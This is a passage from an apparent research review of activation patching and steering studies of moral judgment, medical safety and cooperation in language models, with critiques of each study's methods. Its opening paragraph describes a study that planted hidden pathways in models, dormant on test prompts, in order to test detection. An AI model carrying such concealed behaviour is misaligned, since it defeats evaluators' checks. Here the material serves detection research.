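Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when a successful patch depends on a normally inactive pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed later layers into unusual states. By turning the pathways off, they could tell which successful patches had depended on them.

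Checking whether the patched activation looked normal didn't reliably identify the false successes. On a task where the model chose "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A better test held every neuron in the later layers within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

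In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same measure detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted pathways that kept each neuron in range. Methods that search for the most effective direction to change require more caution. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of such a search's successes worked through the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range.

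None of these experiments copied activations from one model into the other. Doing so creates a mixture that neither model produces by itself. The range test also needs examples of the recipient giving the patched answer without a patch. The utilitarian model hardly ever defects, so a researcher who patched it to defect would have few such examples for comparison. A patch that makes the deontological model cooperate should be easier to check, because that model often cooperates without one.

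### Several circuits for one behaviour

A pathway can pass all these tests without being the only valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this problem non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

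The count treats two circuits as different even if they differ by one connection, so many of the 85 may be nearly identical. But the problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem.

Yavuz found something similar in pretrained language models, using two-step questions such as who the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* is. The first step gives Simba, and the second gives his enemy, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 of 32 questions across three models, and random neurons never had the same effect.

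Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer ranged from one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. A pathway found in a close moral decision is therefore more likely to have substitutes, though Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results.

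The content swap again weakened the simplest interpretation, because swapping in values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92 per cent. Much of the effect therefore came from disruption rather than from information about Simba.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Someone who only wants the utilitarian model to defect can use any pathway that works. But a researcher who claims that two models decide for different reasons must also rule out interchangeable pathways.

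### Seventeen heads from a clean model

In 2026, a researcher posted an experiment that ran several of these tests on a same-ancestor pair. The recipient was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after LoRA training on bad medical advice, and the donor was the same model without the adapter. The search covered 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, and had four steps:

1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed them, and keep the top 200.
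2. Copy each one from the clean model and keep those that clearly moved the answers to multiple-choice medical questions towards the safe option.
3. Measure each remaining unit's effect on a set of school science questions.
4. Add units one at a time, keeping each one only if it improved the medical score without lowering the science score too far.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. The researcher then had the models write answers to 36 new medical questions. A separate language model rated the answers without being told which method had produced them.

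| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, unchanged | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One feature from a dictionary trained on both models | 1 | 4 | 31 |

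The heads restored almost all of the clean model's safe behaviour. Few-shot prompting, which puts examples in the prompt, worked much better than changing one direction or feature, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Any claim that an internal intervention is effective should therefore include a comparison with this baseline. The heads' advantage over few-shot prompting is clearer in the unsafe answers (1 against 9) than in the safe ones (27 against 23).

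Copying the heads raised the multiple-choice medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. It also raised the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the medical gain may reflect a general push towards correct answers. Science accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, so the patch did no obvious damage. A stricter control would have been to copy random heads from layers 12 to 19 and rate the resulting written answers too.

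It is also unclear where the difference between the models begins. If the adapter changes only MLP weights, as the researcher says, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models and pass on a difference that arises elsewhere. But then the first step of the search should have discarded every head, so the researcher's description may be incomplete.

The researcher did not copy the same heads from the fine-tuned model into the clean one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clean model needs them to give safe advice. A related test added one direction, taken from the difference between the models, to the clean model. The clean model's multiple-choice score fell from +25.1 to −0.2, as if it had learned to give bad advice. Yet only 2 of its 15 written answers were unsafe, compared with 1 after adding a random direction of the same size. A patch that reverses a cooperate/defect score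 could also leave the model's written answers mostly unchanged, so researchers should check those answers too.

Tests of unrelated abilities need to cover other dispositions as well as knowledge. In a separate search for units behind sycophancy, removing any one of the three highest-scoring heads left the science score intact but reduced agreeable answers from 99 per cent to between 51 and 82 per cent.

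The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. This required loosening the limit on changes to the science score, because the setting tuned on Qwen had stopped the search at five units. The researcher used one training run per model and calls the work exploratory.

### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

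A pathway that passes every test so far may still be mislabeled. Xu and Sun (2026) tested this for steering vectors in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They compared Kantian deontology, a rule-based theory, with act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B.

To build a vector, the researchers gave a model each moral dilemma twice, once with an instruction to apply one framework and once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons. The vector was the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, at layer 20 of 32. They also tried two other ways of calculating it. They built the vectors from 64 dilemmas and tested them on others, adding the vector while the model wrote its answer. Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how far each answer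 applied each framework.

The usual comparison is with the unsteered model. Xu and Sun instead compared each vector with its rival:

$$\text{Specificity}(K) = Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)$$

Here $Y_K$ is the Kantian score, and $v_K$ and $v_U$ are the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. Suppose the Kantian score is 0.40 without steering, 0.60 with the Kantian vector and 0.58 with the utilitarian one. The Kantian vector raises the score by 0.20, but its specificity is only 0.02 because the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.18. Xu and Sun averaged the Kantian and utilitarian specificities and set 1/12 (about 0.083) as the smallest useful difference.

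On the first eight test situations, all 18 combinations of model, method and strength fell below that margin. The table shows results for the main method at its higher strength over all 32 test situations. The prompting column gives the same measure when the prompt names the framework.

| Model | Prompting | Steering | Upper limit for steering | Pairs of vectors giving identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
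| Llama | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The models could clearly distinguish the frameworks when prompted, but the two vectors were practically interchangeable. Their geometry helps explain why. Any two such vectors can be written as a shared part and a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d \qquad v_U = s - d$$

If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the specific part $d$ accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of their squared length. The cosines were between 0.85 and 0.90, so $d$ accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as a vector built from an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

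The vectors may have been too weak, since none raised its own framework's score by the margin that counts as useful on the first eight test situations. Stronger vectors at layer 20 still had at most about a sixth of prompting's effect and reached that margin only in OLMo. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, reached it in all three models, so the test can detect a real difference. A second judge agreed on which results fell below the margin, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34, which makes the ratings a weaker part of the evidence.

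Xu and Sun also tried patching, replacing the last prompt token's state at every layer with its state under a framework instruction. This recovered at most a tenth of prompting's effect on the answers, which suggests that the model gets the framework from the instruction's earlier tokens.

Xu and Sun changed the activations of ordinary models, and they note that trained adapters might separate the frameworks better, so these results don't show that the two Gemma models share a moral pathway. But anyone who calls R deontological should still compare it with the matching pathway from the utilitarian model. One way is to copy the same edges from each model into the selfish one, which has learned the answer format but usually defects. The table gives invented changes in the decision score, averaged over both labellings.

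| Source of the pathway | Opponent cooperated | Opponent defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model | +1.5 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Utilitarian model | +1.5 | +1.4 | 0.1 |

The two pathways have the same effect after the opponent cooperates, so testing only that history could not distinguish them. Only the deontological model's pathway makes the choice depend on what the opponent did, as its reward required. If that pathway had also added about 1.4 after the opponent defected, "cooperation pathway" would be a better name for it.

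## What model comparisons have found about moral judgment

No published study appears to list the pathways of two models trained on different moral rewards, such as Tennant and colleagues' deontological and utilitarian models. Yuan and colleagues looked for separate utilitarian and deontological branches, but only within single models. The closest studies compare a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version to find what fine-tuning changed. Two of them, one on judgments of intention and one on the framing of moral dilemmas, are detailed enough to examine closely. Both offer evidence on whether fine-tuning gives a model new moral information or changes how it uses information it already has.

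### Harmful side effects and intention

People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, even when the person who caused it didn't care about it either way. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for this asymmetry, known as the Knobe effect, in three open-weight models before and after fine-tuning.

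The researchers used 80 short scenarios from an earlier study of 283 people. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Half the scenarios have a harmful side effect and half have a helpful one. The Knobe gap is the average rating for the harmful half minus the average for the helpful half. To imitate the variety of human answers, the researchers collected 283 ratings per scenario from each model, randomly varying the sampling settings.

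| Model | Harmful / helpful before fine-tuning | Gap before | Harmful / helpful after | Gap after | Lowest gap with patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap also grew in three other models, from −0.05 to 1.70 in Llama 3.2 1B, from −0.09 to 3.08 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.39 to 6.07 in Gemma 2 27B. The 22 people who rated 20 of the same scenarios had a gap of 3.15, so the gap in Gemma 2 27B was almost twice the human one.

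All six pairs showed the same result, so the change in behaviour is well supported, but the kind of change is less clear. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's intentionality ratings by 4.5 points for harmful side effects and 2.8 points for helpful ones, so much of the training effect was a general increase in these ratings. In Gemma 2 27B, the ratings for helpful side effects fell slightly. Two models can therefore acquire similar gaps between harmful and helpful ratings through different changes, which a researcher who measures only the gap would miss.

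The pretrained models' small gaps are also hard to interpret. Their average ratings lie between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale. A model that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 in both conditions and have no gap, so a small gap isn't enough to show that a model is unbiased.

### What the patch removed

To locate the effect, Raimondi and colleagues ran a scenario through the pretrained model up to a chosen layer, copied its residual stream into the fine-tuned model, and used the fine-tuned model's remaining layers to produce the rating. They did this for every layer and reported the lowest gap. They conclude that the bias is in specific middle-to-late layers and that patching one critical layer eliminates it.

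Each patch replaced the whole residual stream at one layer with the pretrained model's, so a patch near the last layer would give roughly the pretrained model's own gap, regardless of where training had changed the model. A sweep over all the layers was therefore almost certain to include a layer where patching gave a small gap.

The lowest gaps are smaller than those of the pretrained models, with transfer fractions of 1.18 for Llama, 1.04 for Mistral and 1.14 for Gemma. Picking the layer with the lowest gap may explain why these fractions exceed 1. The published algorithm collects one rating per scenario at each layer, compared with 283 per scenario for the unpatched models, and the lowest of 32 independent noisy estimates falls about two standard deviations below their average. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same 80 scenarios on which they reported its gap.

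A less welcome explanation is that the best hybrid gave nearly the same rating to every scenario, which would produce a gap of exactly zero. The paper reports the patched gap but not the two average ratings behind it, which would help distinguish these explanations. If both averages were 8, that would mean the hybrid still attributes intention freely but no longer does so more in harmful cases, whereas it might have stopped judging the scenarios if both were 5.

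The researchers did check for general damage, using four standard benchmarks. They report that the patched models score around 1 per cent lower than the fine-tuned models. But that figure is an average, and for Mistral it combines a loss of 9.8 points on one benchmark with a gain of 5.9 on another. The table shows the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last column gives the share of fine-tuning's effect on the score that the patch reversed.

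| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | Patched | Fine-tuned | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.4 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 80% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 96% |
| Gemma, MMLU | 69.0 | 69.7 | 71.9 | 79% |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 53.4 | 54.1 | 7% |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 46.1 | 55.9 | 74% |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 55.4 | 60.2 | 33% |

On MMLU, every patched model scored close to its pretrained version, so the patch undid much of fine-tuning's effect on exam answers, which have nothing to do with judging intentions. In Mistral, it undid most of the effect on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. These scores look more like a partial return to the pretrained model than the surgical change Raimondi and colleagues describe. Llama's TruthfulQA score is the best evidence for their claim, because the patched model kept nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning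 while losing the Knobe gap.

If the hybrids were still answering the question, the results support a narrower claim. The fine-tuned model's late layers can't then produce the gap from the pretrained model's residual stream alone, so the gap must depend on something that training changed before the patched layer. This would be a strong result if the patch were at layer 5, because only five layers would be left to search, but a patch at layer 28 of 32 would exclude very little.

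The patches also ran in only one direction. Copying the fine-tuned stream into the pretrained model would test whether the early changes are enough to create the gap. Choosing the layer on 40 scenarios and testing it on the other 40 would remove the selection effect. Smaller patches would give more precise locations. In *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, copying only 17 heads restored safe medical advice.

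The evidence for middle-to-late layers comes partly from a comparison of activations. At each layer, the researchers took the difference between the residual stream's average over the harmful scenarios and its average over the helpful ones. This difference was small at every layer of the pretrained models and larger in the later layers of the fine-tuned ones. But a small difference can carry as much information as a large one. If two groups differ by 0.1 on average and their members vary by only 0.01, a classifier can separate them perfectly. The pretrained models may therefore have distinguished harm from help without using the distinction in their ratings.

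### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B on 100 dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of the same event. Each account is followed by a question about whether the actions were justified. The framing shift is how much higher the model's "Yes" minus "No" score is after the sympathetic account than after the condemning one.

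| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average framing shift, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine of framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A classifier can detect the framing from either model's activations, but the framing changes only one model's answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model uses a representation that already existed. Prakash and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about entity tracking.

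The cosine in the last row measures whether the framing signal points towards an answer. For layer $\ell$, it is

$$\rho_\ell = \cos\left(\bar{S}_\ell - \bar{C}_\ell,\; u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{S}_\ell$ and $\bar{C}_\ell$ are the average activations at the last token after sympathetic and condemning accounts, and $u$ is an answer's vector in the unembedding matrix. At a cosine of 0, adding more of the framing signal would not directly change the score. Gemma's stream has 2,560 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02. The pretrained value is thus close to chance, while the tuned value is far above it. The two cosines are more informative than the 8.4-fold ratio between them that the paper emphasises, because a ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to chance.

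Some of what the classifier detects may have little to do with morality, because the accounts differ in more than whether they are sympathetic or condemning. In one dilemma, a military leader is about to use a weapon that will kill most of humanity. He narrates the sympathetic account and explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy whom the weapon kills narrates the condemning account. A classifier could tell these accounts apart by their narrators, and a model could reasonably give different answers because the accounts contain different facts.

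In another dilemma, the two accounts focus on different people's actions. The sympathetic account praises a servant who dies holding a door shut so that a girl can escape, while the condemning account blames the family that used him and left him there. A model asked whether "these actions" were justified can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. The framing shift therefore mixes responses to tone with responses to content. This doesn't explain why only the tuned model has a shift, since both versions received the same accounts.

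### Whether the pretrained model answers the question

A simpler explanation for the pretrained model's zero framing shift could be that the model was never going to answer the question. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be a line break, another question or a comment on the story. The paper doesn't report how much probability the pretrained model gave to the two answers.

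The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, and may even support it. With 100 dilemmas, an interval from −0.09 to 0.16 implies the individual shifts had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 logits, compared with about 14 in the tuned model. The pretrained model's preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly changed between accounts with different narrators, facts and even culprits. If the model had judged the cases and resisted the framing, its preference would probably have changed with some of these differences.

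So the study shows that framing doesn't affect the pretrained model's choice between these two words in this format, but not that the model judges the dilemmas impartially. To separate the two possibilities, the researcher could ask the model a factual question, such as whether the servant held the door, using both the original account and one altered so that he runs away. If the model's score changed by several logits with the facts but not with the framing, the null result would be informative. Solved examples in the prompt, like those Liga and colleagues used, would also help, because the model can learn the answer format from them without any change to its weights.

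Cross-model patching would test the study's main claim more directly. The researcher would copy the pretrained model's residual stream after layer 20 into the tuned model, whose later layers would then produce the answer. If instruction tuning changed only how those layers process the framing, most of the 12-logit shift should reappear. Patching the whole stream is useful because it could easily destroy the effect, yet the hypothesis predicts that the effect will survive.

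The Knobe experiment used hybrids of this type, and at least one layer in each model gave a hybrid with almost no gap. Taken at face value, this suggests that the pretrained stream lacked something the fine-tuned late layers needed. The tasks and models were different, and those hybrids may not have answered properly, but the result is a reason not to assume that moral judgments change only at the readout.

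### The heads that carry the framing

*Decoded but Unused* patches activations only within the tuned model, between its runs on a condemning account and a sympathetic one. The researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 20 of 34, at the last token only. Copying it from the condemning run into the sympathetic one closed 89 per cent of the gap between the two scores, while copying it the other way closed 52 per cent. On dilemmas with larger gaps, these figures fell to 79 and 23 per cent.

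They attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn. Its average score was −12 after condemning accounts, −8 after abstract ones and about 0 after sympathetic ones, so a patch towards condemnation pushes the model in the direction it already leans. A patch at one position also leaves the original account in place at all earlier tokens, where heads in later layers can still read it. Such a patch therefore doesn't guarantee high recovery at layer 20, whereas replacing every position would.

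The researchers then ranked attention heads by how strongly the difference between each head's outputs on the two accounts pointed towards "Yes". The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24. The researchers tested heads in groups of ten by mean ablation at the last token.

| Heads ablated | Remaining framing shift |
|---|---|
| None | 12.18 |
| Ten that add most to the shift | 5.04 |
| Ten that most oppose it | 14.65 |
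| Both groups | 7.51 |
| Ten random heads, average of ten draws | 12.41 |

The first group accounts for 59 per cent of the shift, an effect far outside the range of the random draws. The opposing heads' effect resembles the standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues found in factual judgments. The effects of the two groups, −7.14 and +2.47, add up to the effect of removing both, −4.67, so the groups seem to act independently. The researchers selected and tested the heads on the same dilemmas, which may inflate the 59 per cent somewhat but is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

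The ranking tends to place heads that write directly towards an answer higher, and can miss heads that prepare the signal earlier. Another experiment suggests that this preparation matters. At layer 20, removing the "Yes" minus "No" direction reduced the framing shift by 20 per cent. Removing four other directions that vary with the framing, all at right angles to the "Yes" minus "No" direction, reduced it by 82 per cent. Removing random sets of four directions reduced it by at most 23 per cent across 20 sets.

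A low cosine doesn't show that a model ignores a representation. The tuned model demonstrably uses the framing at layer 20, yet its cosine there is below 0.05, as low as the pretrained model's. The pretrained model's flat cosines therefore add little to the finding that its answers don't change.

Identifying the ten heads also doesn't show where instruction tuning made its changes. The heads might have the same weights in both versions but receive a different signal in the tuned one. Swapping their weights, or copying their outputs from one version to the other, would test this. The researchers suggest path patching from the heads onwards, partly because Llama 3.1 8B has a cosine similar to Gemma's but a much smaller framing shift, so something after the heads must determine how much of the signal reaches the answer.

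Several controls narrow down what the signal contains:

- Positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather gave a cosine of 0.02 at layer 25. With the moral question added, it was −0.01. The signal there is not general positivity, but these descriptions involve nobody's conduct, so they can't separate morality from prudence or etiquette. The heads that Liga and colleagues studied responded to all of these.
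- Replacing the names in 40 of the dilemmas reduced the shift from 9.0 to 6.2 logits, so part of it may depend on what the model knows about the characters.
- In 15 of the 17 dilemmas with a negative shift, a wrongdoer narrates the sympathetic account. Leaving those 15 out raises the average shift to 15.2. A pathway that responds to sympathetic framing may respond partly to who is speaking or what the speaker admits.

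The framing shift appears in ten instruction-tuned models from three families and ranges from 3.6 logits in Llama 3.1 8B to 17.8 in Qwen2.5 32B. But the study tested only one pretrained model, so the claim that instruction tuning connects framing to judgment depends on one pair of models.

### Cooperation as a response to words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), a study of the prisoner's dilemma, reached a different conclusion about what instruction tuning does. It examined why models often fail to play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection. When each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, giving one-word answers, Llama 3 8B defected almost every time, while Llama 3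 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round.

The researchers examined three of these models with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. The table gives the probability of "Cooperate", normalized over the two actions.

| Model | Highest value in the late layers | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.39 |
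| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override and the drop afterwards a correction. In the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, the probability rose to 0.99 and no correction followed. They infer that the tendency to cooperate comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. This would reverse the idea that developers train models to be cooperative, but the evidence is observational because the researchers copied nothing between the two versions. The comparison also uses older prompts that they replaced in the rest of the study.

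More seriously, the claim that the size of the correction explains behaviour relies on a description that the paper's own results contradict. The paper matches the final values to how the models play when they reason step by step first, and describes the 70B model as fully cooperative in that condition. But the model's distance from equilibrium there is 0.00, which means it defects almost every time. The final values fit the one-word answers better, since the two models with values above 0.5 cooperate and the one with a value below 0.5 defects.

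Even within Llama 3 8B, the lens values did not track the model's choices. When the researchers removed the name of the game and rescaled the payoffs but kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model's rate of cooperation rose from 2 to 100 per cent, while the final lens value stayed between 0.36 and 0.39. The lens prompts lacked the chat format and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may be why the lens values failed to predict the one-word answers. A pathway traced with one kind of prompt could similarly fail to predict the model's choices on another.

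The causal experiments are stronger. The researchers fixed the residual stream's component along one direction, at layer 22 and the last token only. As they raised the fixed value, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.00 to 0.93, and the text stayed fluent. But when they used new prompts to find the direction again, the same procedure gave directions almost perpendicular to the original, and fixing the component along a new direction had little effect. Running this procedure once on each of two models might therefore show a difference that came from the prompts rather than the models.

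Removing the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by 0.04, compared with 0.22 for removing all 32 heads in one layer. This rules out a large role only for those five heads, and it provides little evidence about heads that get the same information from elsewhere.

The words used for the actions mattered more than the payoffs. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated in only 36 to 52 per cent of rounds, and the late rise disappeared from the 8B model's lens values. A decision score based on "cooperate" and "defect" could therefore pick out components that respond to the moral associations of those words. Tennant and colleagues used neutral action labels, so their models' choices don't have this particular problem, but a researcher who relabelled the actions to make the prompt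 easier to score might introduce it.

### Moral rewards, preferences and legal principles

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* comes closer to comparing rewards. The study trained agents based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with moral rewards, using a random reward as a control, and tested whether persona instructions could undo the moral training. Moral training lowered the representations' similarity to the original model to 0.82 or 0.83 on centred kernel alignment, while the random reward left it at 0.98. The changes are therefore not a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. However, a random reward gives a model nothing consistent to learn, so a selfish reward would be a harder test of whether the moral content made the difference.

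Ablation in the same study identified 25 heads that supported the trained behaviour under attack and 38 that favoured complying with the persona. The framing study also found two opposing groups of heads. If moral training generally works by shifting the balance between such groups, two agents could have the same list of important heads but choose differently because the heads differ in strength. The ablation study's evidence for a simple mechanism is mixed. Steering along a single direction in layer 21 recovered 83 per cent of the average robustness that full training gave, but only 29 per cent of the gap on attacks that asked the agent to play a fictional character.

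*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) proposes that the effects of preference training are concentrated in a model's middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B into its pretrained version, one layer at a time. The test used 80 pairs of responses that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The score was the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the other. Patches around layer 8 of 16 had the largest effects, and patches in the early and late layers did little.

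The small effect of patching late layers is puzzling, because replacing the whole stream after the last layer should give almost the tuned model's own score. Either the patch replaced less than the whole stream, or the two models barely differ on these pairs, in which case the hybrids patched at middle layers overshoot both of them. The score also sums log probabilities over each response without correcting for length. If a patch lowered every token's log probability by 1, the score would rise by 50 whenever the rejected response was 50 tokens longer, even though the model's preferences had not changed.

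Chaudhury also fitted a regression that predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative, so pairs with a larger distance at that layer had a smaller gain. The results suggest that activations from the middle of this model can influence the score, but they are weak evidence that preference training is stored there. The response pairs are also not moral dilemmas.

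An independent researcher's experiment with legal principles, posted in 2026, raises a different doubt. A language model scored 49 landmark United States Supreme Court cases for how much the decision relied on each of five principles, including free expression and due process. The researcher then tried to predict these scores from other models' activations at the last token of a prompt asking how the court should rule. This worked for most of the instruction-tuned models but not for their pretrained versions.

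This result can be reconciled with the finding that the pretrained Gemma model already represented moral framing. Pretrained models may hold such information at the tokens of the text but not gather it at the last token, because they aren't about to produce a ruling. Separating two kinds of account is also much easier than predicting five graded scores from 49 cases. Repeating the regression on activations from the case description would show whether the pretrained models don't represent the principles or only represent them at earlier tokens.

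The researcher also copied activations from the tuned models into the pretrained ones, using the layers that best predicted the principles. Only Gemma 2 27B then wrote opinions that cited principles as its tuned version did. Most of the other patched models produced incoherent text. Qwen2.5 7B cited the intended principles in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 7 of 12 for its tuned version, so patching can't simply have transferred the tuned model's ability. Writing an opinion takes hundreds of tokens, and a pretrained model that receives a useful vector may still not reliably answer the prompt. A forced choice between two rulings would avoid this problem and give the researcher a decision score to use in patching.
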